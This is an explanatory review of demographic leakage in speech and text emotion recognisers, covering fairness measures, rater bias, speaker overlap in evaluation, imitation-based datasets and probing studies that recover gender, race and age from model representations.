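# Demographic Leakage in Speech and Text Emotion Recognition

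## Emotion recognisers and the meaning of demographic leakage

An emotion recogniser is a computer model that takes a speech recording or a piece of text and returns an emotion label, such as "angry" or "sad", or a score on an emotional scale. Developers build these models for uses such as customer service, mental health monitoring and education. The signals of emotion also carry information about identity. Pitch tends to rise when a speaker gets excited, but it also differs between men and women and between adults and children. Word choice reveals dialect and age as well as mood. A model that learns from pitch and wording can therefore also learn information about the speaker or writer.

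Demographic leakage is how well someone could predict a demographic attribute, such as gender, age band, accent or nationality, from numbers that a model computed for another purpose. Engineers sometimes also use "leakage" to mean speaker overlap, a separate fault in which the same speakers appear in both the training and the test data.

### From recording to label

The speech model in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) has a typical design. A stack of filters slides along the raw sound wave and produces a short list of numbers for each small step in time. Transformer layers, which language models also use, then adjust each list according to the rest of the recording. The model averages these lists over time into a single list, whatever the recording's length, and two small final layers turn that list into a prediction.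 The part that produces the averaged list is the encoder, the averaged list is the representation (or embedding), and the final layers are the classifier.

The encoder learns most of what it can do before it is trained on any emotion labels. In one common scheme, wav2vec 2.0, the training procedure blanks out stretches of the signal and the model has to pick out what belongs in each gap. The encoders that Wagner and colleagues compared had been trained on between 960 hours of English audiobooks and 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. The researchers then adjusted them on emotion data. Earlier systems relied on features that engineers chose by hand, and *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists speech rate, pitch and intensity among the usual ones. Pitch also carries information about gender, so leakage predates large encoders. But a general-purpose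 encoder learns the structure of speech as a whole, and the gap-filling task does not reward it for discarding information about the speaker.

Text recognisers work the same way, with a language model as the encoder. The model splits the text into pieces, computes a list of numbers for each, and passes a single summary list to the classifier.

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) write the sequence as X → Z → Ŷ, where X is the input, Z the representation and Ŷ the prediction. The speaker's group, A, is usually not an input to the model, but the voice itself carries information about it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain that "fairness through unawareness", or leaving the attribute out, fails because other features predict it.

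### Categories, scales and whose judgement counts

Some recognisers choose among emotion categories. Others rate the speaker's emotion on scales. The two most important scales are activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. Anger and joy are both high in activation but differ widely in valence.

Sound and wording are not equally good guides to the two scales. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained an audio model and two text models on the same podcast recordings. They scored them by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), the usual measure for scales:

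CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, and the σs and μs are their standard deviations and means. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A model scores lower if its predictions rise and fall with the labels but are consistently too high. On held-out podcast speech, the audio model scored 0.65 for activation, and the text models scored 0.31 and 0.32. For valence on a different collection of monologues, the text models did better, scoring 0.62 and 0.64 against the audio model's 0.42.

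The labels come from listeners and readers. MSP-Podcast, the speech collection behind much of this research, held 267,905 utterances from 3,641 speakers in the version that *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) uses. At least five people rated each clip. As *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) explains, the raters score each scale from 1 to 7 and the average becomes the label. They also choose a category, and a clip with no clear majority is labelled "mixed". For GoEmotions, a widely used text collection, three to five people read each Reddit comment and tick any of 27 emotions or "neutral", according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

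So the "true" answer is usually what other people thought they heard or read, and it can differ greatly from what the speaker reports. In the monologue collection, speakers rated their own state straight after talking. El-Tawil and colleagues found no agreement between these ratings and those of outside raters on activation (a CCC of −0.04) and modest agreement on valence (0.30). Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. However, the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them roughly in an observer's position.

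Outside annotators do no better with text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts and then asked outsiders to label the same posts. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement is probably over fine distinctions between similar emotions, since there were 28 labels to choose from. In the customer-service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between customers and annotators averaged 0.21 on a similar scale. Some customers reported annoyance in messages that annotators read as neutral.

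A recogniser's "error" on a clip is therefore a departure from the raters' impression, and the raters may have been wrong about the speaker. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition* that a model that estimates people's impressions will also absorb their biases, including any tendency to judge one group's voices differently from another's.

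### Leakage, disparity and harm

Demographic information can pass through four stages: data, representation, output and use. It enters with the data. *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of a training set in which women speak most of the happy clips, so a model may come to associate a feminine voice with happiness. The model's representation may then encode the information, the information may shift the output, and the output may change how someone treats the speaker. No step guarantees the next, and three different terms distinguish them.

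*Leakage* means that a demographic attribute can be predicted from a model's representation or output. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the encoder's frozen representations. *Disparity* means that the outputs are less accurate for one group or err in a particular direction, for example by rating one group's voices as angrier than the raters did. *Harm* means that somebody is worse off. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) distinguishes allocative harm, in which a group loses out on resources or services, from representational harm, in which a system reinforces a stereotype about the group.

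Suppose a call centre uses a recogniser to flag angry callers. A probe can tell male from female callers 90% of the time, but the recogniser's final layers give no weight to the features that encode gender, and it catches 75% of angry callers of either gender. In this case there is leakage but no disparity. If the final layers do use those features, the recogniser might catch 80% of angry men but only 60% of angry women. This disparity causes no harm if the company notices it in testing and never switches the system on. It does cause harm if the company switches the system on and supervisors ring back only the callers it flags, because angry women are then less likely than angry men to get a call back.

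Many engineers treat a representation that reveals group membership as a fault in itself. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, call this a misunderstanding. They say that a model "encodes" an attribute when a probe recovers it better than chance, but that this does not show that the model represents identity as such or uses it as a shortcut. The result also depends on the test data. If the men in a test set happen to be angry more often than the women, a probe could predict gender better than chance from a representation that captured only anger. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, think that leakage and output disparity are closely linked, but they still define them as separate quantities and then have to prove the connection.

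An emotion recogniser's output is computed from its representation, so the output cannot contain more information about a person's demographic group than the representation does. A downstream system (the product, decision process or study that takes the output as its input) can have more information, since it may also have the customer's name and date of birth on file.

### The measures

We start with a recogniser that labels each recording as angry or not angry. We write Y = 1 when the raters called a recording angry and Ŷ = 1 when the recogniser did.

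- The **true positive rate**, or recall, is the share of angry recordings that the recogniser reports as angry: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
- The **false positive rate** is the share of recordings without anger in which it reports anger anyway: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).
- **Unweighted average recall (UAR)** is the share of each class that the recogniser gets right, averaged over the classes. If 90 clips in 100 are neutral and 10 are angry, a model that answers "neutral" every time is 90% accurate, but its UAR is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance for two classes.
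- An **error gap** is the difference between two groups in any such measure.
- **Demographic parity** holds when the recogniser reports anger equally often in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- **Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, holds when both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If only the true positive rates have to match, the condition is called equal opportunity.

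When there are more than two emotions, researchers usually evaluate each one separately, counting it as positive and all the others as negative. Tsai and colleagues then take the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate across all emotions and pairs of groups. A single figure is convenient, but squaring removes the sign of each difference, so a model that misses women's anger and men's sadness can score the same as one that misses both emotions in women.

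Models that rate emotion on a scale need a different measure of the gap between groups. Wagner and colleagues subtract the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for men from the CCC for women. Gorrostieta and colleagues split the activation scale at 3.5, compute recall for "low" and "high" speech, take the female-minus-male difference in each and add the two. Both methods can miss a model's tendency to overrate or underrate a group. If a model rates every woman as more excited than she sounds, women's recall goes up for high activation and down for low, and the two differences can cancel. The CCC penalises an offset equally in either direction, so a model could overrate one group and underrate the other by the same amount without producing a gap.

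### When parity and equal error rates conflict

Suppose raters hear anger in 40 of 100 recordings from group A and in 20 of 100 from group B. The first two columns of numbers below show results for a recogniser that works equally well on both groups. The last column shows the best possible results for group B when its share of flagged recordings is raised to match group A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, flags raised to match A |
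|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, flagged | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Angry, missed | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Not angry, flagged | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Not angry, not flagged | 54 | 72 | 64 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 36% | 23% | 36% |

The original recogniser satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, because it flags 36% of group A's recordings as angry and only 23% of group B's. Raising the number of flags in group B to 36 would achieve parity, but only 20 recordings in that group are angry, so at least 16 of the flags would be false. Group B's false positive rate would then be at least double group A's.

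A better recogniser would not help. A perfect one flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so demographic parity forbids it, which is one of the main objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against parity as a standard. Zhao and Gordon put a number on the cost. In any group, the error rate is at least as large as the difference between the share flagged and the share that is really angry, since every surplus flag is a mistake and so is every missing one. If both groups have the same share flagged, q, their error rates are at least |q − 0.40| and |q − 0.20|, and these add up to at least 0.20 whatever q is. In general, with π for the share of each group that is angry (its base rate) and e for its error rate:

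e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

One group could bear all of it.

Even perfect anger labels leak group membership in this example. Guessing "A" for every angry recording and "B" for the rest gives 120 correct guesses out of 200, where chance would give 100. An encoder could remove that information only by losing some of the information about anger. Parikh and colleagues use this to argue against removing all group information from representations. If Z is independent of A, then so is Ŷ, so parity holds, and with different base rates any recogniser better than guessing must then have unequal error rates. They prefer to make the representation independent of the group among recordings that share a label, which yields equalised odds and preserves the difference in base rates.

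All of this assumes that the 40 and the 20 are correct, which is a large assumption in emotion recognition because the figures are raters' impressions. Suppose that 30 speakers in each group were angry and the raters heard anger more readily in group A. The recogniser in the table would still pass equalised odds, since the test compares its output with the same raters' labels. It would fail demographic parity, which ignores the labels. Which measure to trust therefore depends on whether the difference comes from the speakers or the raters. Speakers' own reports could help to settle that, but El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio collections that include them for activation and valence.

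## How training data tie emotion to the speaker

Training a general-purpose encoder to recognize emotion will keep or strengthen its speaker information if that information helps predict the labels. In most collections of emotional speech it does, because the same few vocal cues convey both emotion and identity, some groups receive certain labels more often than others, many collections have only a handful of speakers, and raters may judge one group's voices less accurately than another's.

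### The same cues in different voices

Suppose a man normally speaks at a pitch of 120 hertz and a woman at 200, and a recogniser receives a clip of each at 200. The man is speaking well above his usual pitch and is probably excited, while the woman is speaking at her normal pitch. Pitch alone cannot separate the two cases, but a model that also detects the speaker's sex from other features of the voice can compare each clip with a suitable baseline. Information about the speaker can therefore help a model recognise emotion even if men and women are excited equally often. People also differ in their normal loudness, speaking rate and voice quality (how breathy or harsh a voice sounds), so these features pose the same problem.

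Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, estimated how much the link between sound and emotion varies from person to person. They gathered 3,252 minutes of speech from 432 people around the world, using only recordings in which the speaker meant to convey a known emotion. Much of it was acted. They reduced each recording to seven acoustic factors, including voice quality, loudness, pitch, pitch variation and tempo, and gave each emotion a score. For anger:

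score = a + Σₖ xₖ (gₖ + cₖ + sₖ + iₖ)

Here xₖ is the recording's value on factor k, and gₖ is that factor's weight for anger in all speakers. The terms cₖ, sₖ and iₖ adjust that weight for the speaker's culture, sex and individual habits, and the constant a reflects how common the label is. The model outputs the emotion with the highest score. If everyone expressed anger the same way, the three adjustments would be close to zero.

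The shared weights accounted for only 20–25% of the model's predictions. Individual differences contributed most for every emotion except surprise, and culture usually came second. Sex made less difference than either. Women's anger was acoustically closer to men's anger than to any other emotion. With shared weights alone, the model's unweighted average recall over seven categories was 40.8%. It rose to 48.6% with adjustments for culture, and to 69.8% with further adjustments for sex and the individual speaker.

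Those three figures measure how well the model fits recordings it has already seen, and a model with separate adjustments for hundreds of people can fit a lot of chance variation. When van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri ran a preliminary test of this kind of model on new speakers, recall was only 22.7%, compared with 14.3% for chance. "Culture" is also hard to separate from the habits of particular research groups, because each collection usually comes from one country and one language. Real differences between collections, rather than sampling error, accounted for between 87% and 98% of the variation in the estimated weights, depending on the emotion and the acoustic factor. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, likewise reports too little agreement between studies to describe definitively how any specific emotion sounds.

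The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but information about who is speaking can clearly help a recogniser. A representation may contain some of this information because it makes the emotion easier to recognise, and an engineer who removes all of it may also remove the baseline.

### Unequal label frequencies

Speaker information helps in a cruder way when the labels are unevenly spread across groups of speakers. For example, a training set might have 1,000 clips of men and 1,000 of women, with raters labelling 40% of the men's clips and 20% of the women's as angry. A slightly raised voice is an ambiguous cue that occurs in 40% of the angry clips and 20% of the others, whatever the speaker's gender. The clips with a raised voice then divide as follows.

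| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised voice, labelled angry | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Raised voice, not labelled angry | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Share labelled angry | 57% | 33% | 46% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of anger given the cue = odds of anger in the group × P(cue | angry) / P(cue | not angry)

For men this gives odds of 40/60 × 2 = 4/3, or a probability of 57%, and for women odds of 20/80 × 2 = 1/2, or 33%. A model that cannot detect gender can at best estimate 46% for everyone.

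Training usually minimises the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. On these 520 clips, the best model that doesn't use gender has a loss of 0.690, and the best model that does has a loss of 0.661. The improvement is small, but training accumulates small improvements, and the loss includes no penalty for using gender.

If the recogniser must choose between "angry" and "not angry", the model without gender labels all 520 clips "not angry" and gets 240 wrong. The model with gender labels the men angry and the women not angry, and gets 200 wrong. Using gender improves overall accuracy but creates an error gap between men and women, because the model mislabels the 120 men who were not angry and misses all 80 angry women.

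Gender affects the estimate less when the voice gives stronger evidence. With a cue that is twenty times as likely with anger as without it, the best estimate of the probability of anger is 93% for a man and 83% for a woman, so the difference shrinks from 24 percentage points to 10. Gender therefore has the most effect on ambiguous clips, where a listener would also find it hardest to spot a mistake.

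Whether using gender is a mistake depends on where the 40% and 20% anger rates came from. If the people the model is later used on show anger at those rates, its probabilities are correct on average, though its errors still differ between men and women. But if the rates are an accident of how someone chose the clips, and 30% of each group are angry in actual use, the correct probability of anger given a raised voice is 46% for everyone. The model then overestimates that probability by 11 percentage points for men and underestimates it by 13 for women.

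Depression research is an extreme case because every recording of a person carries the same label, so a model that recognises the voice can repeat the label. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 189 people, each of whom a questionnaire had classed as depressed or not. They tested a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model on the same 714 segments from 38 people after training it on each of two sets of 5,117 segments. In one training set, 714 segments came from those 38 people, and in the other, none did. The model was 97.65% accurate with the overlap and 58.74% accurate without it. With the overlap, it also identified the speaker 90.95% of the time, compared with 2.63% for random guessing. Since the amount of training data was the same, the overlap accounts for the difference.

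### Few speakers

In collections of acted emotion, each actor records every emotion, so knowing the actor or the actor's gender doesn't help predict the label. But these collections have few speakers (four in SAVEE, ten in EMO-DB and 24 in RAVDESS), and researchers often test models on the same actors they trained them on.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much reported accuracy depends on testing models on speakers they were trained on. They trained seven models from five published papers in two ways. In the control condition, they split the clips at random, so every actor could appear in both the training and test sets. In the strict condition, they kept all the test speakers out of training. Accuracy was lower in the strict condition for all 21 combinations of model and collection, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of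 five of the models in per cent, first with shared speakers and then with new ones. Guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other two collections.

| Model | Altered copies made before the split | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | No | 85 → 71 | 97 → 90 | 84 → 59 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74 → 52 | 79 → 60 | 64 → 33 |
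| Vision transformer on sound spectra | No | 52 → 39 | 62 → 53 | 55 → 33 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 92 → 55 | 93 → 64 | 89 → 30 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 85 → 37 | 93 → 55 | 88 → 25 |

The two remaining models are variants of the convolutional network, with similar results.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu's data do not quite support their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers and not emotions. In a balanced collection, a model that recognised only the actor would score at chance in both conditions. To do better on familiar voices, it must also have learned something about emotion, such as how a particular actor sounds when angry, and recognise the same signs in another clip. What it has learned does not carry over to strangers, as the individual adjustments in van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's model would lead one to expect. "Poor generalisation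 from few voices" therefore describes the problem better than "memorised identity". In the depression data, by contrast, identity alone does predict the label.

The size of the drop fits this interpretation only loosely. The drop averages 45 points on SAVEE, where holding out one of four speakers leaves at most three for training. But it is larger on RAVDESS (31 points on average) than on EMO-DB (25), even though RAVDESS has more than twice as many actors, so the number of speakers cannot be the only factor.

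Part of the drop comes from how some training sets were enlarged, not from the speakers' voices. Engineers often add altered copies of clips to a training set, with some noise, a shifted pitch or a different speed. If they do this before splitting the data, a copy of a test clip can end up in the training set. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reproduced this practice in the control condition for the four models whose designers had used it, but altered only training clips in the strict condition. The drop for those models therefore combines the effect of new speakers with the loss of the copies. They lost between 29.2 and 63.1 points, while the three models without altered copies lost between 6.9 and 31.4. The two sets of models also differ in design, so the copies may not explain the whole difference.

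Another test suggests that pitch-shifted copies explain much of the drop in accuracy. EmoFormer's designers had reported results on EARS, a collection of 107 speakers, and accuracy there also fell from 80% to 50% when Baah-Mensah and Owusu held speakers out. They read this as evidence that small collections do not cause the drop. However, their EARS set has 749 clips covering seven emotions, which is exactly seven clips per speaker and probably one for each emotion. If a speaker's only angry clip is in the test set, the model cannot have learned from other clips how that person sounds when angry, but it may well have trained on a pitch-shifted copy of the test clip.

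The frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder performed best on new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tentatively suggest that its earlier training may have removed the characteristics of individual voices. The depression study is evidence against this, since Yeh and colleagues identified 38 speakers with 95.94% accuracy using a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder. More likely, training on 960 hours of other people's speech gave the encoder features that work for unfamiliar voices, without removing information that identifies the speaker.

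A much larger emotion collection does not guarantee similar accuracy across speakers either. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers at Apple on podcast speech from more than 1,800 speakers and tested them on the company's own recordings of 85 people. The model that did best on this measure had an unweighted average recall above 0.75 for only 11.6% of those people, and above 0.5 for 39.5%. Mitra and colleagues attribute the weak results to disagreement among raters and to the large share of neutral clips in the training data. Recall for a single person can also vary widely if that person has only a few clips of some emotions.

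A dataset with few speakers also has few members of each demographic group. The acted collection IEMOCAP consists of five sessions, each with one man and one woman. If the women happen to express sadness unusually quietly, a model cannot distinguish that coincidence from a general fact about women. Having equal numbers of men and women or equal label frequencies does not solve this.

### Who rates the recordings

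Raters may judge emotion more accurately in some voices than in others. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies in which listeners judged emotion from speech or from sounds such as laughs and sighs. The speakers came from 26 cultural groups and the listeners from 44. Listeners recognized emotion better than chance in speakers from other cultures and better still in speakers from their own, a difference psychologists call the in-group advantage. The advantage was larger when the speaker's and listener's cultures were further apart on a standard set of cultural dimensions.

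*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), an earlier meta-analysis that was not limited to voices, found an in-group advantage for ethnic and regional groups as well as national ones. The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact. Majority members judged minority members less accurately than minority members judged majority members, which matters if most raters belong to the majority. *Cultural in-group advantage* compared African American, European American, African and European students as judges of African American and European American faces and voices. The advantage sometimes followed culture and less often race, so a rater's racial group may be a poor guide to which voices that rater will judge well.

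Lower accuracy can distort the labels in two ways. If raters' mistakes about a group are not skewed towards any emotion, that group's labels are noisier but not biased. If the mistakes are skewed, they make label frequencies differ between groups, as in the earlier example. Suppose 30% of the clips in each of two groups are angry, but raters miss a third of the angry clips in one group because the accent is unfamiliar. Only 20% of that group's clips are then labelled angry, and a model trained on these labels can predict them more accurately by recognising the accent.

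The rater's gender affects ratings too, although the evidence is thin. In IEMOCAP, each clip's label is the emotion with the most votes. Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, compared the labels of 7,362 clips with the consensus among the male raters and among the female raters.

| Voted label | Men's consensus matches | Women's consensus matches |
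|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 35% |
| Happiness | 92% | 81% |
| Anger | 91% | 51% |
| Sadness | 86% | 54% |
| Frustration | 29% | 76% |
| All | 81% | 60% |

The differences are striking, but IEMOCAP had only six raters, two men and four women, so two men with unusual habits could produce the whole pattern. Chien and Lee built a recogniser that lets the user switch between a male and a female perspective, and it predicted both sets of ratings well. For neutral speech, its F1 score (which combines recall with the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) was 81% against the men's ratings and 87% against the women's. The disagreements must therefore have been regular enough for a model to learn. But the same six people rated the whole collection, so the model may have learned their personal habits rather than anything general about how men and women listen.

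A gender stereotype in the ratings would mean that listeners of either sex hear the same delivery as angrier or more upset when it comes from a woman than from a man. Chien and Lee's comparison cannot detect this because it divides raters, not speakers, by gender.

For most collections, people outside the team that built them could not check who the raters were. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviewed 130 emotion databases that appeared between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 55 contained only audio, 48 only images or video, and 27 both. The table shows how many of the 130 gave demographic information.

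| Information given | About the people recorded | About the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of men and women | 94 | 18 |
| Age range | 49 | 9 |
| Ethnicity or race | 53 | 13 |

Gender was close to evenly balanced in the databases that reported it, but age and ethnicity were not. Ages typically ranged from about 20 to 45, with few children or people over 65. White people were the majority in 84% of the databases that included them. Black people and Latinx or Hispanic people each appeared in only eight databases, always as a minority, with average shares of 9% and 7%. Of the 13 databases that described the raters' ethnicity, only one included Black raters and only one included Latinx or Hispanic raters. The languages in the speech databases came mostly from a few families, and 42 of the 60 reported were Indo-European.

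These counts include both voices and faces, and a database that does not report ethnicity may still include people of varied ethnicities. Gender balance is also only partly reassuring, because the emotion labels can differ between women and men even when a database has equal numbers of each.

### Recording the same expression in many voices

One remedy is to collect the data so that emotion and speaker vary independently. *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior* (Brooks, 2023) describes a study by Hume AI, a company that develops models of vocal expression. The researchers started with thousands of recordings of vocal bursts, which are wordless sounds such as gasps, sighs and chuckles. People in the United States, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela listened to these recordings, said what emotions they heard, and made 282,906 recordings of themselves imitating the sounds. Another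 7,879 people then judged the imitations.

Because each seed reappears in many voices, a speaker's gender or age should give no clue to the emotion. In terms of the earlier example, men and women are equally likely to be angry before the cue is considered, so a model cannot lower its loss by assuming that one group is angry more often. The researchers trained a network on the imitations and tested it on the original seeds. It distinguished 24 kinds of vocal expression, and 21 of them had the same main meaning in all five countries.

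The method also works for sentences. Schuller, Batliner and colleagues (2023), in *The ACM Multimedia 2023 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, used the Hume-Prosody collection, for which 1,004 people in the United States, South Africa and Venezuela recorded 51,881 imitations of more than 5,000 seed clips. As *The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Learning for Audio Workshop* (2024) explains, workers recruited online heard a seed and repeated the sentence with similar prosody. They also ticked the emotions they heard in the seed. If 30% of the people who imitated a seed ticked "anger", every imitation of that seed received 0.3 as its share of anger, before rescaling.

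That labelling rule assumes that all the imitations succeeded. If older speakers, or speakers with a particular accent, reproduced the seeds less faithfully, their labels would be wrong more often, and the errors would not be visible in the data. A second round of listeners, as in the vocal burst study, can check for this. It could also provide the missing test for stereotypes. If raters consistently hear more anger when women imitate a seed than when men do, either the women imitated it differently or the raters judged them differently, and acoustic measurements could help decide which.

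Randomisation removes the advantage from unequal label frequencies, but information about the speaker still helps a model determine whether a pitch of 200 hertz is high for that person. Brooks's claim that training on imitations forced the network to ignore the participants' particular voices is therefore too strong.

Imitated vocal bursts still carry information about the speaker. *Burst2Vec* (Anuchitanukul and Specia, 2022) used 59,201 of these bursts from 1,702 people, which Hume AI had released for a competition. Its models, trained to predict country and age as well as emotion, identified the speaker's country out of four with an unweighted average recall of up to 0.69, where chance is 0.25. Accent in the usual sense can hardly explain this, because the clips contain no words. Participants recorded themselves on their own equipment, so differences in microphones and rooms may have helped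 the models identify some of the countries. Age was harder to predict. The best estimates were off by 3.6 years on average, among speakers who were all between 20 and 39.

Anuchitanukul and Specia also noticed that the American participants tended to be older than the others, so a model could estimate age partly from country. Assigning expressions at random does not remove this link, because it does not randomise who signs up. The two researchers tried to balance the data by repeating clips with rare combinations of labels, but the average error in the age estimates rose from 3.6 to 4.2 years. They thought the model learned false patterns from the rare clips because these had to be repeated so often.

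A deeper limitation is that imitation suppresses the differences between people that van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found to matter most. *EmoGator* (2023), which describes a rival collection of vocal bursts, warns that copying a seed could narrow the range of expression within an emotion. Its 357 speakers each recorded three sounds for each of 30 emotions without a seed, so the labels are equally frequent for every speaker and people were free to express each emotion in their own way. However, two people's versions of "anger" may no longer be the same expression, so a difference between groups could come from how they express anger as well as from how their voices sound. A recogniser trained only on imitations may treat everyone alike when they copy the same clip, but still misread people whose own way of sounding angry was not among the seeds.

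## Recovering speaker attributes from emotion models, and training models to hide them

Information about the speaker can help a model recognise emotion, but this doesn't show how much of that information a given model contains. Probes of speech models can usually predict gender well above chance. There is strong evidence that text models encode dialect, and weaker evidence that they encode gender and age. Training models to hide speaker information reduces it but rarely removes it.

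### Running a probe

To test whether a trained emotion recogniser encodes gender, a researcher freezes its encoder, passes recordings of men and women through it, and trains a probe to predict gender from the resulting representations. The researcher then tests the probe on new speakers and compares its unweighted average recall (UAR) with the chance level of 0.5.

A probe must be tested on speakers who are not in its training data, because otherwise it can recognise a voice and repeat the answer it learned for that voice. In the depression study by Yeh and colleagues, a classifier using a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder was 76.75% accurate when its training data included the test speakers and 54.06% when it did not.

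Men and women must also be equally common within each emotion label, because otherwise a probe can predict gender from emotion alone. For this reason, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained and tested their probes on balanced data, even for encoders trained on unbalanced data. If men wrote 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones, a probe could guess the writer's gender with 68% accuracy from a representation that encoded only sentiment, and encoded it correctly for 80% of the texts. With equal numbers of men and women in each label, the probe's accuracy would be 50%.

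A probe's score is a lower bound on leakage. A classifier that can predict gender shows that the information is there, but a better classifier might still succeed where one fails.

### Gender in emotion representations

In *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2020, first released in 2019), Jaiswal and Mower Provost were, to their knowledge, the first to compare this kind of leakage across sound, text and the two combined. They were concerned that a phone or smart speaker might send a server representations of a recording instead of the recording itself, on the assumption that this protects the user.

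The experiments used four collections: IEMOCAP, with ten actors; MSP-Improv, with improvised scenes by 12 people; MuSE, with monologues by 28 people on emotional topics; and 13,555 clips from MSP-Podcast. Only two of the collections had transcripts good enough for the text network. The audio network received the energy in 40 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and the text network received 300 numbers for each word. Each network averaged its results over time into a representation, and a combined network joined the two. Separate versions of the networks classified activation and valence as low, medium or high. The table gives the UAR of a classifier that predicts gender from the representations.

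| Input and collection | Activation model | Valence model |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, MSP-Improv | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Audio, MSP-Podcast | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Audio, IEMOCAP | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Audio, MuSE | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Text, IEMOCAP | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Text, MuSE | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Both, IEMOCAP | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Both, MuSE | 0.73 | 0.64 |

None of these networks had gender as an input or a target. The audio models leak much more when they predict activation than when they predict valence, probably because activation depends heavily on pitch and loudness, and pitch differs between men and women. For valence, audio leaks only 0.01 more than text. Jaiswal and Mower Provost conclude that leakage "compounds" in combined models, which leak 0.06 more than audio alone for valence but only 0.01 more for activation.

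The audio results are more striking than they look because the researchers had normalised the sound for each speaker. They subtracted the speaker's average energy in each frequency band and divided by its standard deviation. This removes differences in average energy between low and high voices, so the network must have picked up gender from something else, such as how energy in different bands rises and falls together.

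The two researchers do not report balancing gender within each emotion label, so some of the leakage could be emotion in disguise. It is possible to work out how much the labels could explain. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of men's and women's clips with label k, the best UAR that anyone could get from the labels alone is

½ + ¼ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Reaching 0.73 this way would require, for example, that 73% of the men's clips and only 27% of the women's be high in activation. A difference that large is unlikely, although a representation can encode finer differences in emotion than three labels do.

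Jaiswal and Mower Provost also simulated an attacker who has a copy of the encoder and a separate set of recordings labeled by the speaker's gender. Their "privacy metric" is 1 minus the attacker's UAR, so it runs from 0, when the attacker is always right, to 0.5, when the attacker does no better than chance. The metric was 0.30 for the IEMOCAP audio model of activation, so the attacker's UAR was 0.70.

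In a second attack, membership identification, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's recordings were in the training data. Revealing this could be damaging if the data came from therapy sessions. The attacker learns from speakers known to be in or out of the training set, then guesses about others. For activation, the attack's UAR was 0.71 to 0.75 with audio models and 0.59 to 0.60 with text models, where chance is 0.5.

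Elazar and Goldberg tested a much larger text model, DeepMoji. Its developers trained it on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suited each tweet, and promoted it as a general encoder of sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. The table compares probes on DeepMoji with small encoders that Elazar and Goldberg trained specifically to predict each attribute. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Attribute | From DeepMoji's representations | From an encoder trained for the purpose |
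|---|---|---|
| Race | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Gender | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Age (18–34 or 35 and over) | 67.1% | 64.8% |

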